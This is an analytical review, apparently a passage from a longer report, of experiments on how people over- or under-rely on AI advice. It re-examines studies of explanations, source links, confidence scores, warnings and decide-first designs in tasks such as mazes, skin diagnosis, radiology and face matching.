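Subtracting the equation for accuracy from the one for agreement gives *o* = ½ + agreement − accuracy. Accuracy was 59.4 percent without the chart and 59.8 percent with it. Overreliance, the share of wrong advice that participants followed, therefore fell from about 49 to 47 percent, while underreliance, the share of correct advice they rejected, rose from about 32 to 34 percent. With the chart, participants followed slightly less of both the correct and the wrong advice, and were hardly any better at telling the two apart.

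Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer. They measured the gap in each person's accuracy between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart.

However, the number of decisions doubled each time, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60 percent of the time about both groups would still show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run in advance that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but the gaps they found are so close to these figures that luck could account for the whole decline.

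### Trust and responsibility

An explanation might lead people to follow wrong advice for several reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on research suggesting that people treat a persuasive written explanation as a substitute for checking. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether explanations also have this effect by making an AI seem more competent or more responsible for the result.

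In March 2025, researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. A randomly chosen 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. They counted harmful switches, in which someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and helpful switches, in which someone gave up a wrong answer for right advice. The average participant made about one harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones.

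Afterwards, participants rated how clear they had found the AI's reasoning, how competent it seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which tries to divide the link between two things into separate routes. They estimated three routes from clear reasoning to harmful switching:

- Direct: among people who gave the AI equal trust and equal responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (−0.255).
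- Through trust: people who found the reasoning clearer thought the AI more competent, and people who thought it more competent made more harmful switches (+0.211).
- Through responsibility: people who found the reasoning clearer held the AI more responsible, and people who held it more responsible made more harmful switches (+0.217).

Overall, people who found the AI clearer made more harmful switches (−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173), because the indirect effects through trust and responsibility together outweighed the direct benefit. The analysis found none of these effects to be significant for helpful switches.

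This would explain why an explanation can inform people and mislead them at the same time. But the routes start from how clear people found the AI, which the researchers did not control. They controlled only who saw an explanation, and seeing one made the AI seem only somewhat clearer (0.192). The correlation between seeing an explanation and harmful switching was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over the twelve cars. Among 200 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish whether explanations increased or reduced harmful switching.

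The ratings may also be linked for other reasons. Someone who thinks highly of computers might call the AI clear, competent and responsible, and also follow its advice, without any one of these causing another. Participants filled in the questionnaire after making their decisions, so some may have been justifying what they had already done, as Skitka's students may have been. Matschak and colleagues also tested a model in which trust and responsibility influence each other. It fitted the data only slightly worse than their own model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which influences which.

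The direct benefit of finding the AI clear is the least certain result. Before any adjustment, people who found the AI clearer made slightly more harmful switches (correlation 0.139). The benefit appears only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant, and people's ratings of clarity and competence were so closely correlated (0.774) that their effects are hard to separate.

A better test would change trust or responsibility directly. For example, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they will have to justify every decision to someone else. If those participants made fewer harmful switches, both with and without explanations, that would be much stronger evidence that a sense of responsibility protects people from wrong advice.

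## Why explanations help in some experiments and mislead in others

Haag found a small gain on average, but explanations clearly helped in some experiments and did harm in others. One difference between these experiments is how much work people had to do to check the advice, even when they were given an explanation.

### Mazes with the route drawn in

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a set of five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through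 a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. On the smallest mazes (10 by 10), seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, presumably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. On the largest (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and solved more mazes correctly. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit on the medium mazes, but didn't find one.

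Results may differ between experiments because people can follow a system's advice, check it or do the task alone, and they pick whichever seems worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task.

The other experiments varied the effort needed to check the AI's answer and the reward for getting it right. When the researchers replaced the drawn route with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits as often as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version and the AI suggested a wrong exit to each of them only three times. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part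 of their pay to see an explanation, and they gave up more for a drawn route than for written directions.

A simple inequality captures the choice between checking advice and following it blindly. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *c* the effort of checking it, *s* the effort of doing the task alone and *b* the value of a right answer, all measured in minutes of work. Someone who checks spends *c* every time, and also spends *s* whenever the advice turns out to be wrong, but then gains *b*. If checking always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

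*c* < *q* × (*b* − *s*).

Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to decide a case alone and thinks a right decision is worth an hour of her time. If the system is wrong in one case out of five, she should check its advice as long as this takes less than 8 minutes. If it is wrong in one case out of 50, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 48 seconds. An explanation that gets people to check a mediocre system may therefore go unused with a good one. These limits depend on what a right decision is worth to the official, which may be much less than it is worth to the claimant.

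Vasconcelos and colleagues apply their account to earlier experiments in which explanations failed, including those by Bansal and colleagues. Judging a beer review is so easy that an explanation saves little effort, while an argument about a logic question can be as hard to follow as the question itself. This is plausible, but it interprets results that were already known. The failed prediction about medium mazes shows that researchers can't yet use the account to predict how hard a task has to be before an explanation helps.

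Few existing explanations make an AI's answer as easy to check as a line drawn through a maze does. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges this and suggests that "maybe we need to build some".

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

The drawn route saved effort and also showed people whether the AI's answer was correct. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They look for complementary performance, in which a person with an AI does better than either would alone.

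Verification can produce this result even with a poor AI. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, that a person working alone is right in a share *h*, and that the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right. She accepts its right answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

In an example from Fok and Weld, a person's accuracy would rise from 80 to 82 percent with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time, and to 96 percent with one that is right 80 percent of the time.

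The same kind of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer at a glance. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". An AI can also give a right answer for a bad reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

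Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, including the mazes, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both.

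This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results were known. Some of their decisions are debatable, such as counting written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for the logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues. Someone else might have sorted a few studies differently and found a weaker match.

An explanation may help an overseer even when it does not describe how the system reached its answer. For example, an overseer can check that a route leads to an exit without knowing how the AI found the route. But an auditor who wants to predict how the system will behave in other cases still needs an accurate account of how it works.

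People can rarely verify a decision that depends on a prediction, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Verification also requires some knowledge of the task. Almost anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but few people can judge whether an irregular border on a mole is a sign of cancer.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested explanations of AI skin diagnoses in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In one of their two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph both with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12.

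All four groups saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Three also saw an explanation, which was a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs, or a few sentences by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each format raised or lowered people's accuracy, compared with their judgements without AI.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
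|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanation changes average accuracy by

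4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*) = 11.3*p* − 6.5

percentage points. This is positive when *p* is above about 58 percent. The AI in the experiment was right 83 percent of the time, so the written explanation raised average accuracy by 2.9 points. Over 1,000 photographs, it would add about 40 correct answers where the AI was right and remove about 11 where it was wrong. Making the AI more accurate would reduce the number of people in the second group, but the explanation would still make errors more likely in their cases.

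An explanation that only made people more willing to follow any advice would break even when 50 percent of the predictions were right. The higher break-even point here suggests that the written explanation also made people slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People may also have already agreed with most of the right predictions, which would have left less room for improvement.

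The calculation assumes the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. They probably wouldn't, since people who keep noticing mistakes may stop trusting both the AI and its explanations. The 6.5-point loss is also uncertain, because each person saw only two wrong predictions. The break-even point would be 38 percent if the true loss were 3 points, and 68 percent if it were 10.

The 58 percent figure also doesn't show whether people should use the AI at all. On the same assumptions, lay people do better with the written explanation than without any AI only if the AI is right more than 61 percent of the time. For the prediction alone, the threshold is 63 percent. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, people would do better with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but best without the AI. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*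 that the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, attributes the overall improvement to the high accuracy of the AI models the team trained.

The AI improved accuracy mostly on harmless moles. Across all formats, it raised accuracy by 6.1 points overall and by 11.1 points on harmless moles. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those must have risen by only about one point, although missing a melanoma is a worse mistake than misdiagnosing a harmless mole.

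The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI wrongly classified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Such asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a lay person can't know how much it should count in a particular case. The explanation was plausible but wrong, in Fok and Weld's sense.

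When the AI was right, people also followed written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor more readily than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs. Readers who can't judge an explanation's content may have to rely mostly on how well it reads.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to look at photographs of various skin diseases and type up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79 percent of cases. Its advice raised the share of cases in which the physicians' first diagnosis was correct by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

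However, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. If physicians were also right about 11.5 percent of the time in the cases where the AI was wrong, a drop in accuracy could reveal overreliance in only about one in nine of those cases.

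The experiment could easily have missed a fall in physicians' accuracy, because the expected fall was small. Lay people's accuracy was 69.7 percent without AI, and wrong predictions with written explanations lowered it by 21.1 points, so they lost about 30 percent of their right answers. If physicians had lost right answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points from 11.5 percent. About 38 physicians saw each format, and each faced two or three wrong predictions. At 11.5 percent accuracy, they would have given about 11 right answers per format, and a 30 percent loss would have removed about three.

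Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that the students relied on the AI more. This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people because the task was the same. But part of the comparison depends on counting "deferential" participants, who gave correct diagnoses only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance of getting two cases wrong (0.885 × 0.885). Many people could therefore count as deferential because they didn't know the answer, and medical students probably know less than physicians.

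A better test would count how often physicians wrote down the AI's own wrong diagnosis. Physicians could still have an advantage over less experienced people. The lead author, Orson Xu, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for less experienced people the explanation may itself become part of the evidence. But physicians may also have deferred more when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own.

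The physicians gained less from the written explanations (17.7 points) than from the prediction alone (25.8 points), the opposite of the pattern among lay people. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations reduced the physicians' gains.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which radiologists benefited from a written explanation. Researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

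One group of radiologists saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and another saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

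The researchers think radiologists benefited because they could better judge whether the model was right. If so, those who saw the reasoning should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than those who did not. The table shows how often each group followed the model. Where the model gave a list of diagnoses, following it means choosing the first one.

| | Bare diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
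|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the model diagnosed correctly (of 20) | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often (30.4 percent) as those who saw hardly any explanation (30.6 percent). The largest difference was that those who saw the full reasoning more often followed right diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations. This improved their accuracy, but it looks more like persuasion than careful checking.

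The model also did better when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, diagnosing 16 of 20 patients correctly instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90 percent of the time, so the extra correct diagnosis could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, even if they had read only the model's conclusion. This could explain more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

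The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than those who saw only a diagnosis. But among patients for whom all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. They note that this comparison excludes the patients for whom the advice mattered most. The 7.2-point advantage was also no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills (7.0 points, −0.9 to 14.9).

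The list of diagnoses did worst at protecting radiologists from mistakes. They followed 80 percent of its wrong first choices when the explanation was also incorrect, and 63 percent when the explanation was correct. For three of the seven patients whose first listed diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. The researchers suggest that five named options can seem like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. The 80 percent figure comes from only a few patients, and they weren't all the same patients that the model misdiagnosed in the other formats. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that people will check advice more carefully if they see several alternatives.

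### Sources and contradictions

A language model can also link to sources that its reader can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared such links with written explanations. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often participants followed Theta's answer.

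| Theta's answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any help, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both, but the increase was larger for right answers (11 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points). On these figures, an explanation raises accuracy as long as the model is right more than about 30 percent of the time. The break-even point for moles was 58 percent, so it depends heavily on the task.

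Sources had a different effect. People who saw links but no explanation followed more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. There is no break-even point, because accuracy rises whether Theta is right or wrong. The gain on right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was.

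The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, which is not always true of sources that language models provide. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but opened none. Those who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with, and they still followed the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, so a list of sources can reassure people who never read it.

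People can sometimes find a mistake in the explanation itself. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People followed wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent.

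The contradictions did not make people very suspicious. When Theta gave no explanation, people followed about 73 percent of its wrong answers, so a contradictory explanation was only slightly better than none. Kim and colleagues did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so the three questions involved may have differed from the others in other ways.

The other nine wrong explanations probably gave readers little help. The researchers had produced them by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it mostly gave consistent reasons. The written explanations of moles had a similar weakness, because the language model was explaining a diagnosis that another model had already made. A deployer who asks a language model to explain each result of an existing risk score in plain English would be using the same method.

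### What the reader can check

The evidence for verifiability is the strongest, because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed how easy the explanations were to check while keeping the task the same. But they recruited the people who saw written directions separately from those who saw the drawn route, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also used mazes and made sure that the route exposed every mistake. The results for sources suggest that verification also helps with ordinary questions, as long as people do it.

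The evidence on expertise is weaker. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be physicians, and the physicians in the skin experiment were too inaccurate on their own for the results to show whether they resisted wrong advice. Expertise should still matter, because some readers can verify an explanation that others can't. A dermatologist might check a sentence about an irregular border against the photograph and hundreds of earlier patients, while a lay person could check it only against the photograph.

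Fluency is the least certain of the three, because the written explanations of moles were easy to read but also differed from the heat maps in content. In the mazes, written directions did not make people accept more wrong exits, so text does not always persuade. To test fluency separately, researchers could give people the same reasons in polished and clumsy versions and compare how often they follow wrong advice.

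A welfare caseworker can verify some explanations but not others. If a system flags a claim because the tenancy agreement is missing, she can open the file and look for it. If the agreement is there, she has found a mistake. If it is missing, the explanation is accurate, but she still doesn't know whether the claimant is committing fraud. An explanation that recent changes of address "are often associated with fraudulent claims" may sound just as reasonable, but she cannot use the file to check whether it is true of this claimant.

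## Warnings, confidence scores and deciding before seeing the advice

A deployer can also try to reduce overreliance without explaining why the system produced a result. It can warn the caseworker that the system makes mistakes, show her how confident the system is about each claim, or have her decide before she sees its advice. Warnings and confidence scores are disclosures, so they count as transparency. Having her decide first is workflow design, and it usually means temporarily withholding information from her.

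### Warnings and training

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it can't help people tell wrong answers from right ones. At best it makes people less willing to accept advice in general, which should reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

A warning may not have even that effect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a randomized trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it did not work. The researchers had given every patient signs of both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong. The trial therefore tested whether a warning makes people less willing to change their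 minds, not whether it helps them recognise a mistake.

Stronger instructions can fail too. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. A computer's judgements influenced them even when the researchers had told them to ignore it.

People do respond to accuracy figures. In another experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed a face-matching system more often when the researchers implied that it was highly accurate and less often when they implied that it wasn't, although its real accuracy stayed the same. An accuracy figure can correct a false impression of a system, but it changes how readily people accept all of the system's advice. A lower figure should therefore again lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct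 advice.

Training can cover more than a warning does. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, training about this bias reduced only errors of commission. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course. Their first-choice diagnosis was still right less often when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors (76.1 percent of cases) than when none did (90.5 percent).

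According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of those physicians consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't scored equally well in both groups, the 14-point gap in average diagnostic scores means a gap of about 20 points among those who did. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These seem to be shares of all trials, not just those with wrong advice, so overreliance as defined here would be higher. The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets differ from the public in many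 ways besides their training, so the comparison can't show why they followed wrong advice less often.

None of these experiments retested people weeks or months later, so it is unclear how long any benefit of training lasts. Practicing with a system that fails may work better than being told that it can fail. Such practice seemed to protect Manzey's students, though only within one session. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for medical students that combines both approaches. Students attend a lecture on AI's limitations, then practice diagnosing patients with a chatbot.

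### How confidence scores can help

Unlike a warning, a confidence score can differ from case to case. A system is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80 percent should be right.

Suppose a welfare system makes 1,000 recommendations. It marks 800 as 95 percent certain and 200 as 70 percent certain, and both figures are accurate. It will make about 40 mistakes in the first group and 60 in the second. A caseworker who checks only the 200 less certain recommendations will review about 60 percent of the mistakes with a fifth of the work of checking them all.

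The other 40 mistakes are now harder to catch because they carry the same 95 percent label as 760 correct recommendations, so she has a reason to accept them. If the system is overconfident and is right only 85 percent of the time in the first group, that group contains 120 mistakes instead of 40.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. A system that is right 80 percent of the time and gives every output a score of 80 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a caseworker decide which claims to check. To help people accept fewer wrong outputs and reject fewer right ones, the scores have to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones, and people have to act on the difference.

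Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found some benefit from confidence scores in an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence alongside their own, but not in the groups that considered reflective questions from the AI or gave it feedback.

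However, each group had only 18 people. The AI was also right about 77 percent of the time, so people may have become more accurate just by following it more often. Participants did need help rejecting wrong advice. Before they saw any of the aids, they gave up 94 of their 203 right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

Other results are less encouraging. The lay people who judged moles all saw the AI's confidence, but its wrong predictions still made them much less accurate. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), some participants saw an explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, a message giving its confidence. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw only the explanation.

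People can also lose trust in an overconfident system if they see its mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, simulated two AI assistants for answering science questions, one well calibrated and one overconfident. Given how the answers were generated, those the overconfident assistant marked 90 percent should have been right only about 77 percent of the time. People learned the right answer after every question, and low trust was more common among those with the overconfident assistant. A loan officer who never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid doesn't have the same chance to discover that the scores are too high.

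### Designs that make people think first

People who see advice before thinking about a case may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts this, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the system's.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the first forcing design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the second, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two different designs.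 The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent but did not significantly change overall accuracy. People may therefore have done worse when the AI was right. If *r* is their accuracy on those meals, then for the forcing designs

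0.75 × *r* + 0.25 × 27 = 57,

which makes *r* about 67 percent. The same calculation gives 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Underreliance would then have risen from about 28 to 33 percent. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that the designs reduced one error partly by increasing the other. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI at all.

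The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a delay or a button.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding thinking, a trait called need for cognition. On meals the AI got wrong, the forcing designs raised the rate of completing the whole task correctly from 2 to 11 percent among the half who enjoy it most. The other half's improvement, from 3 to 6 percent, was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore worry that forcing designs widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups got much better at picking out the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

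Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary explanations. The half who enjoy thinking more also trusted and liked them less, even though they gained the most from them. The other half trusted and liked both about equally. A deployer that chose a design by asking the staff who most enjoy thinking which one they preferred could end up with the one that misleads them more. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may put up with such designs in high-stakes work, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort.

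Another approach is to leave out part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks, like the mazes, have answers that people can check, so leaving out part of the explanation may just have made checking harder.

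### When deciding first backfires

A later experiment, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite of what Buçinca and colleagues would predict. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. About half saw the prediction immediately, and the others answered first and could then change their answer.

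People who answered first followed significantly more of the wrong predictions. Their odds of following one were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise overreliance from 40 to 51 percent, for example. They agreed with the AI slightly more overall, though that difference could be due to chance, so there is no sign that they rejected more correct advice. They also took longer, 16.4 minutes on average compared with 13.8.

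Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view. Another possible reason is that deciding first protects people from wrong advice only when they have good grounds for their answer. Someone who can see rice on the plate can reject a suggestion that ignores the rice, but someone who has guessed from a student's grades that he will drop out has weaker grounds for rejecting a prediction that he will graduate. Spillner and colleagues used only four wrong predictions and participants had nothing at stake, so the result may not hold in a real office. They also cite an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with an AI less often.

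In a dermatology study, Xu and colleagues found some evidence in favour of deciding first. They randomly assigned people to diagnose each photograph either before or after seeing the AI's advice. More of the people who saw the advice first were deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the increase was largest, at 19 points, for those who read written explanations.

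The 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people, because about 19 physicians saw written explanations in each order. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group, although the people who saw the advice first gave their final answers after the researchers had hidden it again.

### Showing advice only when it is needed

If people decide first, the system can also show its advice only when they ask for it or when their decision differs from its own. Kokje and colleagues tested both arrangements with pairs of photographs, using a real AI model that was correct on 92.5 percent of them.

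In the first experiment, 80 people judged half of the pairs with the AI's verdict on the screen. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it. They pressed the key for 26.5 percent of those pairs, and it seems they usually did so because they were unsure. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it. Having to ask made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate on average if they had to ask, but there were too few such pairs to rule out chance.

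In the second, 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to ask for the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They asked for it in about one case in eight, and followed the AI less often when they did. The researchers think that people asked for the verdict when they couldn't decide and for the score when they already doubted the verdict. That doubt made them less accurate when the AI was right. Neither arrangement made people more accurate overall.

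In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's verdict visible from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. Kokje and colleagues report the results as shares of all decisions, and the table converts them into shares of the AI's right and wrong verdicts.

| | Verdict always visible | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
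|---|---|---|
| Final answer went against a right verdict | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer matched a wrong verdict | 28% | 38% |
| Correct decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. By the measures in the table, the last experiment showed the reverse. The conclusion and the table differ because they count different cases. When a right verdict contradicted people's first answer, they kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time, which looks like a lot of underreliance. But their first answers contradicted only about one right verdict in ten, so they went against few right verdicts in total.

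When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who had first answered correctly usually kept their answer, and only 12 percent of all the wrong verdicts persuaded someone to switch. In another 26 percent, people had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw no verdict and did not reconsider. Together these make up the 38 percent. When the verdict was visible from the start, the total was only 28 percent, barely more than the 26 percent that people got wrong on their own. Advice seems to have misled people more when it contradicted an answer they had already given than when they saw it from the start, much as Spillner and colleagues found.

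Because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by about 12 to 1, accuracy was still slightly higher, though not significantly, when the verdict appeared only on disagreement. A border agency that cares most about catching the system's mistakes might prefer to keep the verdict visible, while one that wants the fewest errors overall might show it only on disagreement. An agency that chooses the second design could also have someone else check a sample of the cases where the officer and the system agree, since the design never prompts a second look at those.

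### Adapting to how much people trust the system

All of these designs treat everyone alike, so a change that makes overseers who trust the AI too readily more careful may make sceptical ones reject even more good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried adjusting the assistance to each person's trust. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. For each case, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

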